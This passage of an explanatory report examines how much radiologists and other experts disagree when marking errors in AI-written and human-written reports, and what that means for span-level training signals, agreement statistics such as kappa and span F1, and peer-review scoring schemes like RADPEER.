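# Expert disagreement about errors in span-level supervision of AI models

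## What is a span-level error label, and how is agreement about it measured?

Span-level supervision is the practice of training or grading an AI model with marks on particular words or sentences of its output, instead of one verdict on the whole answer. An expert reads what the model wrote, marks the parts that are wrong, and often notes how much each error matters and what the text should have said. Each mark is a span label. If it also gives the replacement text, it is a correction label. Span labels show which parts of a long answer are wrong, which a single score cannot do. But they also require the expert to make more decisions, so two experts have more ways to disagree. Radiology is a good place to start, because radiologists have studied their own disagreements for years and found many.

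### Five judgements in one label

Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, had nine radiologists review chest X-ray reports without knowing whether a colleague or an AI system called MAIRA-X had written them. Three radiologists read each report. One of the AI-written reports begins by describing a central line, a catheter that runs into a large vein in the chest. According to the report, the line has moved since the last X-ray and its tip now lies over the right brachiocephalic vein. The report then briefly states that there is no other change and lists fluid around both lungs, atelectasis (partial collapse) in both lower lungs, and traces of old surgery.

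Radiologist 1 left the catheter sentence unchanged and added after it that the tip is looped back on itself and should be repositioned. Radiologist 2 rewrote the catheter sentence to place the loop inside the vein and the tip where two large veins meet. Radiologist 2 also changed the statement about fluid to a small amount on the right and a moderate amount on the left. Radiologist 3 changed nothing.

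The most basic judgement is whether there is an error at all. Two of the three radiologists flagged the catheter sentence, and only Radiologist 2 flagged the fluid. A difference between two readings (a discrepancy) does not always mean that someone made a mistake. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), readers who compared trainees' reports with their supervisors' reports dismissed some differences as "stylistic" and others as clinically irrelevant.

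The two radiologists' edits also differ in where the error starts and ends. Radiologist 2 replaced half a sentence, while Radiologist 1 changed none of the existing words. This difference also affects how the error is classified. Sharma and colleagues distinguish omissions, where a whole sentence is missing, from sentence errors, which can be fixed by changing an existing sentence. The study lists Radiologist 1's change as a sentence error, but it added a whole sentence and could reasonably be classified as an omission.

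Agreement about severity is a separate matter. Radiologists 1 and 2 both scored the report as having a critical error. The radiologists agreed less about another AI-written report from the same study. One changed the name of the vein holding a catheter tip from "axillary" to "subclavian" and called the error critical. Another accepted "axillary", added that one corner of the lung lay outside the image, and called that omission clinically insignificant. The third found nothing to change.

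Finally, an annotator has to decide what should replace the wrong text. Radiologists 1 and 2 agree that the catheter is looped, but they place its tip in different locations in their replacement texts, and only one of them recommends moving it. Sharma and colleagues count the two as agreeing because both changed the same sentence.

Few datasets record all five judgements. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a span label as a start position, an end position, a category and an optional reason. The definition doesn't include a correction or a severity, although the categories in the paper's translation task are "major" and "minor", which record severity instead of the type of error. Two collections of "error spans" can therefore hold quite different information.

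### How a label becomes a training signal

Three papers from 2023 set out most of the routes that developers still use. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, paid screened crowd workers to mark errors in a model's answers to factual questions. The workers looked for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, for wrong or unverifiable facts, and for missing information. For each of these categories the researchers trained a reward model, a network that predicts a score. They then trained the language model by reinforcement learning, with this reward at each token t (a token is a word or piece of a word):

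r_t = Σ_k w_k · R_k(segment ending at t) − β · log(P(t) / P_init(t))

R_k is the score from the reward model for category k, and w_k is the weight on that category. The score is applied only at the last token of each segment. A segment is part of a sentence for irrelevance, a sentence for facts, and the whole answer for missing information. The final term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

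A part of a sentence counts as irrelevant if an irrelevance mark of at least five words overlaps it. The language model never receives the exact boundaries of the workers' marks. Wu and colleagues chose these coarse segments because two workers seldom drew the same boundaries but mostly agreed on whether a given segment contained an error. They discarded shorter irrelevance marks, which they attributed largely to uninformative text or overly strict workers.

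Another method turns each correction into a preference pair. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked annotators to rewrite the parts of an image description that did not match the image, then trained the model to raise the probability of the corrected text relative to the original. They collected about 1,400 of these pairs, with an average of 2.65 corrected segments in a 64-word answer. The two texts differ only where the annotator made changes, so the training signal is focused on the errors. Yu and colleagues focused it further by giving tokens in corrected segments a weight γ greater than 1 in the training loss. This method depends on the annotators' replacement text. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, instead had people mark only what they liked and disliked, and the model did the rewriting.

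In mathematics, the natural unit to label is a step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step positive, negative or neutral, up to the first wrong one, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The labelers didn't have to choose boundaries, because each step was on its own line, and they didn't have to write corrections. The neutral label let the researchers wait until test time to decide how to treat ambiguous steps. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which predicts after every step whether that step is correct. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. When the researchers used the model to pick the best of many sampled solutions, the pick was right on 78.2% of the test problems.

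Step labels no longer have to come from people. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists two usual sources, human annotators and the outcomes of continuations that a model samples from a given step, and adds formal proof checking, in which a computer verifies the step. Expert disagreement doesn't affect labels that a proof checker can supply, but no such checker exists for reading a chest X-ray.

The most literal route puts the mark directly on the tokens. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, every token inside a span marked as good receives a reward of +1, every token inside a bad span −1, and everything else 0. The training update is then, in essence, the sum

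Σ_t δ_t · ∇ log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

where δ_t is that reward and π the model's probability for the token it wrote. In this scheme the boundaries matter a great deal, because one word more or less in the mark is one token more or less with a penalty; how noisy marks act on such gradients is a question of its own. An absence of marks also means different things in different schemes. Wang and colleagues treat unmarked text as neutral, while the reward models of Wu and colleagues learn from it as text without errors.

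### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two experts labeled the same way. It overstates agreement about errors, because most text is fine. Sharma and colleagues' radiologists accepted 97.4% of the AI-written sentences unchanged. Two people who each flagged 2.6% of sentences at random would agree on about 95% of all sentences. Errors are more common in mathematical solutions but still a minority. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) reports 129 erroneous steps out of 1,152, or 11.2%, in a sample of Lightman and colleagues' data.

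Cohen's kappa, for two raters, takes out the agreement one would expect if each guessed at their own rate:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely on the same data. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement*, had three radiologists at one hospital read the same 200 chest X-rays. On atelectasis, Radiologists 2 and 3 agreed on 93.5% of the X-rays, but their kappa was 0.216. The unit here is an X-ray instead of a span of text, but the arithmetic is the same. The paper gives only those summary figures, but the following counts reproduce them.

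| | Radiologist 3 marks it | Radiologist 3 does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 2 marks it | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Radiologist 2 does not | 1 | 185 | 186 |
| Total | 3 | 197 | 200 |

Observed agreement is (2 + 185) / 200 = 0.935. Chance agreement is the product of the two radiologists' rates of marking plus the product of their rates of not marking: (14/200 × 3/200) + (186/200 × 197/200) = 0.001 + 0.916 = 0.917. Chance would therefore account for nearly all of the observed agreement. Kappa is (0.935 − 0.917) / (1 − 0.917), or 0.216 when calculated from unrounded values.

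The same two radiologists also agreed about pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, on 93.5% of the films. Their kappa for effusion was 0.80, because they marked it far more often and less of their agreement was expected by chance. Radiologists 1 and 3 agreed about atelectasis on 98% of the films but had a kappa of −0.008. In the same reconstruction, Radiologist 1 marked atelectasis on one film and Radiologist 3 marked it on three others.

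The low kappa is only partly an artefact of rarity. Radiologists 2 and 3 agreed on only two of the 15 films that either of them marked, a real disagreement that the percentage hides. But Radiologist 2 marked 14 films and Radiologist 3 only three, so kappa could not have exceeded 0.34 even if all three had been among the 14. Some of the shortfall therefore reflects a difference in how readily each radiologist calls atelectasis, and kappa does not separate this from disagreement over which films show it. The estimate is also very uncertain. One more shared film would raise it from 0.22 to 0.34, and the paper's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.48.

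### More raters, grades, rankings and free spans

Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to three or more raters. It averages agreement over all pairs of raters and computes the agreement expected by chance from the pooled rate of each label. Pham and colleagues' three radiologists have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.084 for atelectasis.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels. It can also weight disagreements by the distance between labels, so that "minor" against "critical" counts for more than "minor" against "none". Weighted kappa also weights disagreements this way, but only for two raters. *RadJEPA* (2026), a radiology paper, uses weighted kappa for an ordered score, plain kappa for a yes-or-no flag,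 and Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha for agreement among several raters.

Two further measures, both by the statistician Maurice Kendall, compare rankings. Kendall's W describes how similarly several raters rank a set of items, from 0 to 1. Sharma and colleagues found an average W of 0.44 for their radiologists' three-point report scores and called it moderate. That description is probably generous, because W averages 1/m, not 0, when m raters rank independently. The average rank correlation between two raters is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). If the figure covers the three readers of each report, as the design suggests, a W of 0.44 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.16.

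Kendall's tau-b measures how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. It subtracts the number of pairs that the raters put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then scales the result to allow for ties. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) applied it to 300 CT reports into which an AI model had inserted errors. Two radiologists read each report and logged the category, clinical significance and line of every error they found. Tau-b was 0.69 for their counts of all errors and 0.40 for their counts of significant errors. Corbière and colleagues conclude that radiologists differ more over which errors are significant than over which exist.

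The gap does suggest that, but tau-b on counts is weak evidence that radiologists agree on which errors a report contains. Two radiologists who each log two errors in a report, on different lines, have the same count. The 0.69 also partly reflects the design, in which the number of planted errors varied from zero to seven. That number alone correlates with the radiologists' totals at 0.70.

As Kasner and colleagues point out, plain kappa does not work for marks that people place freely in a text, because it needs a fixed list of items that both people labelled. The usual substitute is span F1. Suppose one expert marks "axillary" (8 characters) and another marks "right axillary vein" (19 characters, including spaces). The overlap is 8 characters, which is all of the shorter mark and 42% of the longer one. F1 is the harmonic mean of those two shares, so it is only 0.59, even though the experts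 may have had the same error in mind. A strict version of span F1 also requires the error categories to match, while a soft version ignores them.

Span F1 does not correct for chance agreement, and it ignores agreement on text that both experts left unmarked. Kasner and colleagues therefore report it together with gamma, an extension of Krippendorff's alpha that first aligns the two sets of marks and then scores differences in position and category. Gamma is undefined when one expert marks nothing, which is usually the case when a report is good, so they needed another score for those texts.

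### Why the values do not compare

In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists graded the same 100 AI-written chest X-ray reports in several ways. The chance column below can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| What they graded | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the patient | 55% | 35% | 0.303 | 0.446 |
| Errors after restructuring of the report | 92% | 85% | 0.468 | 0.713 |
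| Errors in a list of abnormal findings | 79% | 77% | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Safety of that list | 100% | 100% | undefined | not given |

The radiologists' raw agreement was far higher on the list of findings than on risk, but their kappa was far lower. For the restructured reports, the same grades give "moderate" or "substantial" agreement on the customary verbal scale, depending on whether near misses get partial credit. Kappa is undefined where both radiologists called every list safe, because the formula divides zero by zero.

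Kappa can be higher for the error type with the lower percentage agreement, even when the two percentages are close. Wu and colleagues' workers agreed about irrelevance on 83% of sentence parts and about missing information on 85% of answers. In the training data, about half the sentence parts contained an irrelevance error, and three quarters of the answers were incomplete. If the workers in the agreement test marked errors at those rates, kappa would be roughly 0.66 for irrelevance and 0.60 for missing information.

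When errors are very rare, the items that neither expert marked far outnumber the rest, and kappa approaches the F1 score computed over the same items, which is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks the two experts made. For the atelectasis films, F1 is 4/17, or 0.24, and kappa is 0.22. This holds only if both measures use the same unit, and researchers have to choose that unit when experts mark spans. The same marks can give low agreement on exact boundaries and high agreement on sentences, as they did for Wu and colleagues.

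## How often do radiologists disagree about whether a reading was wrong, and how seriously?

In peer review, one radiologist judges whether a colleague's reading was wrong and how badly. A span label includes the same two judgements, so past peer reviews give some idea of how reliable such labels can be.

### When a difference counts as an error

Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, objects to loose use of the word "error" because the word implies that a correct reading exists and that the radiologist should have reached it. Surgery or an autopsy sometimes proves what the correct reading was, but Brady notes that reviewers mostly go by what other radiologists think. A common definition of an error is a substantial departure from that consensus. Brady prefers "discrepancy" where conscientious radiologists could reasonably differ.

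The Royal College of Radiologists, the British professional body, makes a similar distinction. Under its *Standards for radiology events and learning meetings* (2020), a discrepancy occurs when a later review, or information about what happened to the patient, leads to an opinion different from the original report's. The discrepancy is an error only if most radiologists should reasonably have seen the finding at the time, without hindsight.

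A reviewer who calls a reading an error is guessing what most colleagues would have seen, and usually already knows the later findings. Brady cites a 1993 study in which Harvey and colleagues reviewed earlier mammograms of women who were later found to have breast cancer. Radiologists who reread the films blind identified signs of cancer in 41% of them, compared with 75% when reviewers knew about the later findings. On those numbers, blind rereading missed nearly half of the cancers that reviewers could identify in retrospect.

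Negligence is a separate question. A Wisconsin appeals court, in a ruling that Brady quotes, accepted that a radiologist can take reasonable care and still miss something that radiologists would, on average, have found.

### How RADPEER scores work

RADPEER, a program of the American College of Radiology, is the most widely used form of peer review in North America. A radiologist reading a new scan often looks at the patient's earlier scans, and so forms a view of the earlier report. In RADPEER, the radiologist records that view as a score. O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, put participation at more than 10,000 radiologists, about a third of those in the United States.

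The original scale had four points. A score of 1 meant that the reviewer agreed with the report. The other scores were for diagnoses that the first radiologist had got wrong: 2 for one that radiologists would not usually make, 3 for one that they should usually make, and 4 for one that they should almost always make. Later changes added a 0 for praise and the option of recording whether the discrepancy mattered clinically. The current version, from 2016, has no 4 and splits scores 2 and 3 by clinical significance. The American College of Radiology's *RADPEER User Instructions* give examples of each:

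| | a: unlikely to be clinically significant | b: likely to be clinically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 2: understandable miss | A 5 mm pocket of air beside the lung on a poor portable X-ray | A subtle 1.5 cm mass in the tail of the pancreas |
| 3: radiologists should get it right most of the time | A 3 cm thyroid mass on a chest CT | A 1.5 cm adrenal mass in a patient who also has a lung mass |

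The split addresses a weakness in the original scale, which had reviewers judge only how readily a radiologist should have made the diagnosis. Researchers nevertheless commonly reported scores of 3 and 4 as "clinically significant" discrepancies. O'Keeffe and colleagues did this with an ultrasound report that had described a renal pyramid, a normal part of the kidney, as a cyst and had received a 3 from the reviewer.

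Some of the remaining distinctions are very fine. In the college's examples, a small subdural hematoma (bleeding under the outer membrane of the brain) on a brain CT counts as a 3b, but as a 2b if the blood lies around the cerebellar tentorium, a fold of that membrane.

Unlike most span labels, a RADPEER score records how excusable a mistake was, but it doesn't record where in the report the mistake is or what the text should have said.

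### Scoring a discrepancy that someone else found

*Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) describes a test of the original scale. The researchers took 25 discrepant cases from their quality-assurance database and removed the reports and the names of the radiologists who wrote them. They then gave 21 subspecialist radiologists the images, the reason for each scan, and a description of the discrepancy. These raters only had to judge discrepancies already described to them, whereas Sharma and colleagues' radiologists had to find the errors in AI-written reports themselves.

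The radiologists still agreed very little, with a kappa of 0.11 on the full scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16). The researchers also merged the scores into two groups, putting 3s and 4s together because those cases go on to further review in practice. That raised kappa to 0.20 (interval 0.13 to 0.27). If half the scores were 3s or 4s, a kappa of 0.20 would mean that two radiologists agreed about further review 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

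In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy at all. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than the kappas, because a single dissenter among the 21 raters is enough for a case to count. If each radiologist had dissented at random only 7% of the time, nearly four fifths of the cases would still have had at least one dissenter. Kappa avoids this problem because it averages over pairs of raters.

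The study found no significant differences in agreement between subgroups of specialists, but it had only 25 cases to divide among them, so it could have detected only large differences.

*Interrater variation in scoring radiological discrepancies* (Mucci et al., 2013) reports a similar result from Britain. Radiologists scored discrepancies from 0 (no error) to 3 (major error). The mean kappa was 0.172.

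Krimli, Shihata and colleagues (2025) found better agreement with the current RADPEER scale. They took the 70 of 1,367 emergency scans on which a consultant's final report differed from a trainee's provisional one. Two board-certified radiologists independently scored each discrepancy. They disagreed on 20% of the cases and judged 64.3% of the discrepancies to be significant. If the 20% counts only disagreements about significance, and both radiologists called discrepancies significant at the same rate, kappa would be about 0.56. If it counts any difference in score, kappa would probably be somewhat higher.

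### How much of the low agreement comes from the choice of cases?

The kappas of 0.11 and 0.172 come from samples that included only cases somebody already considered discrepant. This selection affects kappa because chance-corrected agreement depends on how much the cases differ. Two people can easily agree that a disastrous report is worse than a perfect one, but when the perfect reports are removed beforehand, only the hard comparisons are left.

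Erosheva, Martinková and Lee demonstrated the effect with reviews of grant applications, after an earlier study had found zero agreement among reviewers of top-quality proposals. They used real scores from the full range of submissions to the National Institutes of Health and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, and showed that estimates of agreement will often be zero when they cover only proposals of similar quality, especially the top ones. Such an estimate does not mean that the reviewers are unreliable across the whole range.

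Kappa also rises when easy cases are added. Suppose two radiologists each give a 3 or 4 to half of 100 disputed cases, with a kappa of 0.20. Adding 900 ordinary cases that both consider fine would raise kappa to about 0.58.

| Sample | Both give a 3 or 4 | Only one does | Neither does | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 disputed cases | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60% | 0.20 |
| The same 100, plus 900 ordinary ones | 30 | 40 | 930 | 96% | 0.58 |

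Neither radiologist has changed a single judgement about the disputed cases, but kappa has nearly tripled.

Kappas from mixed samples are about this high. In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, two radiologists scored the differences between ordinary CT reports and specialists' second opinions on the same scans. They found no discrepancy in 46 of the 70 cases, and their kappa was 0.67. Besides its mixed sample, this study differs from the 21-rater study in having only two raters and covering a single disease.

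*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger mixed sample, the screening mammograms of 401,682 women in England. Two readers independently interpreted each woman's mammograms and decided whether to call her back for more tests, so they were not scoring a colleague's work. The readers agreed on 93.6% of first screenings and 97.2% of later ones, and kappa was about 0.62 for both. Quinn and colleagues think kappa is the wrong measure here. First screenings are harder because there are no earlier films for comparison, and the raw percentages reflect this. Kappa did not show this difference because recalls were also less common at later screenings. They advise against using kappa when positive decisions are rare or when comparing groups with different rates of positive decisions.

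The low kappas from discrepant cases therefore don't show that radiologists are unable to tell a bad report from a good one.

Adding easy cases cannot raise the rate at which one radiologist agrees with another's score of 3 or 4. In the table above, that rate is 60% with or without the 900 ordinary cases. The same calculation for breast screening, assuming that both readers recall women at the same rate, gives about 65% at first screenings and 63% at later ones. So even in an unselected population, when one reader wants to recall a woman, the other disagrees about a third of the time.

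Krimli and colleagues' result suggests that a sample of discrepant cases needn't push kappa as low as 0.11. Their sample was probably more varied, since it included every discrepancy that an automated system had picked up, down to trivial ones. But the number of raters, the scale and local scoring habits also differ between these studies, and nobody has separated their effects. The safest reading is that once somebody has singled out a case, one radiologist's score is a poor guide to another's, though how poor varies a good deal. This is a problem for span labels because questionable sentences are the ones that need an expert's judgment.

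### Reading the same scan twice

Peer reviewers start from a colleague's report. Some researchers have instead had radiologists read the same scan without seeing each other's work, then compared the reports.

Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, had scans read twice during routine work at a Montreal hospital. They picked 119 outpatient scans and, after the first reading, put each one into the next day's queue as if it were new. The eight neuroradiologists who read the scans knew that a study was going on, but fewer than 1% of their patients were in it and they could not tell which. One of the researchers then compared each pair of reports.

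The two reports had very high agreement on whether a scan showed anything clinically pertinent (kappa 0.86), but they fully agreed about the pertinent findings in only 75.6% of cases. In 15.1%, one report left out a finding or the two contradicted each other. In another 9.2%, both described the finding but differed on its location or severity.

Both results come from the same reports, but the kappa measures agreement on a yes-or-no question about the whole scan, and two radiologists can both answer yes while describing different things. One patient had a meningioma, a tumor of the membranes around the brain, which one radiologist reported as growing and the other as stable. For another patient, one radiologist reported that a subdural hematoma had resolved completely, and the other that it had only partly shrunk. Comparing span labels involves this finer level of detail, so the 75.6% is more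 relevant than the 0.86.

Radiologists agreed less on incidental findings, which are those unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as old strokes or chronic sinusitis. Kappa was 0.59 for whether a report contained any, and in 29.4% of cases one radiologist mentioned something the other did not.

Guérin and colleagues do not regard all of these discrepancies as errors. In five of the 18 cases with a major mismatch on pertinent findings, one report did not mention the finding, and a radiologist may see something and decide that it isn't worth reporting. Most of the discrepancies would not have changed the patient's care. All eight radiologists had at least one discrepant report, so the discrepancies did not all come from one bad reader.

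Radiologists have disagreed at least this much in other double readings. Guérin and colleagues cite work by Robinson and colleagues in which three observers agreed on 74% of skeletal X-rays, 61% of chest X-rays and 51% of abdominal X-rays. Brady lists a 2008 study by Siewert and colleagues in which interpretations of cancer patients' CT scans differed in 31–37% of cases. The differences would have altered treatment in up to 23%.

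Radiologists also disagree with themselves. In 2010, Abujudeh and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital had three experienced abdominal radiologists reread 60 CT scans without seeing the original reports. The radiologists had written half of those reports themselves, and colleagues had written the other half. According to Brady's summary, the new reading differed in a major way from a colleague's report in 26% of cases and from the radiologist's own report in 32%. The study is too small to show that radiologists agree less with themselves than with others, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement between two radiologists would remain even if both had the same training and standards.

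### Why routine peer review finds so few discrepancies

Routine peer review produces much lower figures. O'Keeffe and colleagues ran a RADPEER-style program in outpatient clinics in Edmonton, Canada, where ten reviewers agreed with the earlier report in 99.1% of cases and scored 12 of 1,705 reports (0.7%) as discrepant. O'Keeffe and colleagues also list six other studies, with rates between 2.9% and 4.4%. Because of such figures, Guérin and colleagues expected a rate of about 5% in their own study, but found three times that.

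Some of the gap arises because double-reading rates are calculated per pair of reports and peer-review rates per single report. If exactly one report was wrong in each of Guérin and colleagues' 18 mismatched pairs, then 18 of 238 reports (7.6%) were wrong. In an example from Brady's review, two observers of emergency X-rays had major disagreements in 5–9% of cases, from which the researchers estimated an error rate of 3–6% for each observer.

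Seeing the first report probably matters more. Guérin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues (not the Wu of the fine-grained feedback study) in which the rate of major discrepancies was 2.0% when the second radiologist could see the first report and 12.1% when they could not. The higher figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 4.4% to 29.4%, but the two intervals don't overlap. The two groups of studies surely differed in other ways too. Reviewers may stop looking for other findings once they have confirmed those in the report. RADPEER rates are low even though the reviewer also has the newer scan, which ought to make old mistakes easier to spot.

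Reviewers also seem reluctant to give a colleague a bad score. O'Keeffe and colleagues describe a study in which some reviewers gave a report a 1, for agreement, but criticized it in their comments. At one institution, the share of 2s ranged from 0% to 7.3% across reviewers. In Edmonton, reviewers gave nine 3s but only two 2s, although 2s are much more common than 3s in most other programs. O'Keeffe and colleagues suspect that their reviewers scored minor disagreements as 1.

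Discrepancy rates also depend on which cases get reviewed. The Edmonton reviewers skipped 24% of the cases that the software assigned to them, and one of the ten skipped 74%. O'Keeffe and colleagues think that reviewers using RADPEER generally probably skip the most complex cases when time is short. Their own program left out CT and MRI, where scores of 2 are more common. None of the 385 mammograms it included had a discrepancy, but most mammograms are screening examinations with nothing significant to find.

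RADPEER's software also holds back any score of 2b or above until the practice's chair or quality committee has reviewed it, and the committee can change the score before the college receives it.

At the other extreme, some studies begin with patients known to be ill. In a 1981 study that Brady lists, Forrest and colleagues looked at earlier chest X-rays of people later diagnosed with lung cancer and found that radiologists had failed to report 40% of the lesions. A sample like this contains no healthy patients to bring the rate down, and the reviewers know what to look for. Brady also cites an estimate by the radiologist Leonard Berlin that errors average 3–5% in day-to-day practice and 30% in retrospective studies. There is no single true rate, because the result depends on which scans the researchers chose, what the second reader knew and what counted as a discrepancy.

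Like a peer reviewer, an expert who marks spans in an AI-written report already has the finished text in view. If the comparison holds, experts will leave errors unmarked that they would have avoided in their own reports, and this should happen most with omissions. But they may be less reluctant to criticize a machine than a colleague, which would lead them to mark more errors.

### From scores to peer learning

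Radiologists have lost confidence in scoring partly because agreement is low. The 21-rater study concluded that peer review based on ratings is "unreliable and subjective" for discrepant cases. The alternative is peer learning, in which a department discusses interesting cases without grading anyone. *Peerless Review*, a 2019 article by Orenstein in the trade magazine *Radiology Today*, reported that peer learning was already replacing scored review.

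Britain's Royal College of Radiologists now recommends against scoring errors at departmental meetings because it considers scoring judgemental and unhelpful for learning. Radiologists discuss anonymous cases, including "good spots", where a colleague caught something easy to miss. When someone has to decide whether a discrepancy was an error, they do so in a separate confidential process.

This is probably better for radiologists, but it makes the records less useful as a source of labels. The meetings produce learning points instead of severity scores, and the college does not require departments to keep a database of the cases.

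American practice is more mixed. The American College of Radiology's *ACR 2026 Updates and On-Demand Recordings* (2026) credits peer learning with moving many practices toward collaborative, case-based review. But the college plans to replace RADPEER with RADPEER QI, which keeps scored review and adds peer learning. The college's *RADPEER* page lists the new program as "coming soon".

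## What happens when radiologists mark errors line by line in AI-written reports?

In some recent studies, radiologists marked individual errors in reports, most of which were AI-written, rather than scoring each report as a whole, as peer reviewers do. Sometimes they also wrote corrected text. These marks are the closest available evidence on how much experts would agree if a developer hired them to produce correction labels.

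The most direct evidence comes from the MAIRA-X study, in which Sharma and colleagues used 600 chest X-ray examinations from 2023 at the Mayo Clinic's Rochester campus. Each examination had two reports, one by the radiologist who originally read it and one by the AI model MAIRA-X. Half the examinations matched the mix of patients the clinic expected to use the system for. The other half all showed catheters or tubes, and the researchers deliberately included rare and misplaced ones. The nine reviewers were six senior radiologists, with 5 to 29 years of experience after residency, and three third-year residents. Two seniors and one resident read each report, for a total of 3,600 reviews.

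The reviewers saw the X-rays, any earlier X-rays, and the report split into sentences. They could change a sentence, delete it or add a new one. They rated an error as critical if it might affect the patient's safety or care, and as clinically insignificant if it probably wouldn't but still needed correcting. The researchers told them not to make stylistic changes, so each flag should mean the report was unacceptable as written.

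### How often a second radiologist repeats a flag

At least one reviewer flagged 671 sentences or omissions. For 553 of these (82.4%), only one of the three reviewers did so.

That percentage counts each flagged item once, however many reviewers flagged it. Someone who plans to train a model on one radiologist's marks would rather know how often a given colleague would have made the same mark. That rate is 15% if exactly two reviewers flagged each of the other 118 items, and 39% if all three did. The study's rates of omissions and sentence errors imply about 855 marks in total, which gives a rough estimate of 30%. Even 15% is well above chance for existing sentences, since marks made on those at random would coincide less than 3% of the time. But the estimate is far below the roughly 65% for breast screening, where readers only had to decide whether to recall a woman.

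Sharma and colleagues also counted agreement generously. Two radiologists agreed if they changed the same sentence or if each added anything to the same report. In one of the published examples, one radiologist added a healed fracture of the upper arm and another added that there was no free air under the diaphragm. This counts as agreement, although neither added what the other did. Reviewers added a sentence in about one in eight reviews of AI-written reports, so some of these matches are bound to happen by chance.

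The reviewers also disagreed about the original reports. They found something to correct in 15.4% of their reviews of these reports, compared with 20.6% for the AI-written ones. Only 14.6% of the items flagged in original reports were flagged by more than one reviewer, compared with 20.1% in AI-written reports.

Sharma and colleagues point out that MAIRA-X would look much better if only errors flagged by a majority counted, but they expect it to compare with the original reports about as it does now. Their counts suggest a less favorable reading. The AI-written reports have 369 flagged items and the originals have 302, a ratio of 1.2. Among items with at least two flags, the numbers are 74 and 44, so the absolute gap shrinks but the ratio rises to 1.7. This could still be chance. The share of flagged items with at least two flags is 20.1% in the AI-written reports and 14.6% in the originals,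 and a simple test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.06.

When only one of three radiologists flags a line, the other two may have missed a real error, or the one may have flagged it by mistake. The counts can't show which happened.

### Marking errors against a reference report

Reviewers of MAIRA-X had to compare text with an image. Corbière and colleagues removed that step for MetricEval-BodyCT, the dataset of CT reports with planted errors that they released with RadMatch. They started with 100 real reports, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. A language model rewrote each report three times, changing the style and inserting up to seven errors, all of which were supposed to be clinically significant. Sixteen of the 300 versions had no planted errors. Two radiologists from a group of four, all board-certified, then compared each version with the real report.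 They didn't see the scan or know which errors the model had planted.

The radiologists logged 1,582 errors in 600 readings. More than half (57%) were invented findings, 14% were errors of certainty, such as a possible diagnosis stated as definite, and 9% were omissions.

False flags seem to have been rare. In 32 readings of the 16 reports without planted errors, the radiologists logged three errors and called none of them significant. Missed errors were more common. The model planted 1,072 errors and two radiologists could log each one, which gave them 2,144 chances. Even if every error they logged was a planted one, they left 26% of those chances unused, assuming they never logged the same error twice. They may have noticed some of these errors and thought them too trivial to record. Still, they had a correct report to compare against, which an expert who labels new AI output usually doesn't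 have.

The two radiologists' agreement on the number of errors had an overall tau-b of 0.69, but it varied by type of error. It was 0.82 for invented findings, 0.66 for omissions and 0.59 for errors of certainty. An invented finding appears in the text, whereas a reader only notices an omission by checking the reference report for anything missing from the new version.

Radiologists agreed more closely on ReXVal, a set of chest X-ray reports that Feiyang Yu and colleagues published in 2023. It pairs each of 50 reference reports with four candidates taken from other examinations. Six radiologists counted the errors in each candidate. *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) lists the six types of error they looked for as false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severity, mentions of a comparison with an earlier scan that are not in the reference, and omissions of a comparison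 that is in the reference. The radiologists' agreement on the total number of errors was 0.81.

Reports that differ a lot are easier to rank, and a report about another examination can be nearly right or wrong in almost every line. The planted errors in MetricEval-BodyCT, by contrast, left most of each report intact. The higher agreement on X-ray reports therefore doesn't show that radiologists are more consistent about X-rays than about CT. ReXVal also has only 50 reference reports, and Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, note that other researchers have questioned its reliability.

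*Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* describes a task that leaves even less to search for. Four breast radiologists and four residents looked at 100 pairs of reports, each consisting of a resident's draft and the supervising radiologist's final version. No AI had written these reports, but the readers' job resembled marking spans, and the software highlighted the supervisor's additions in green and deletions in red. For each pair, the readers answered yes or no to three questions:

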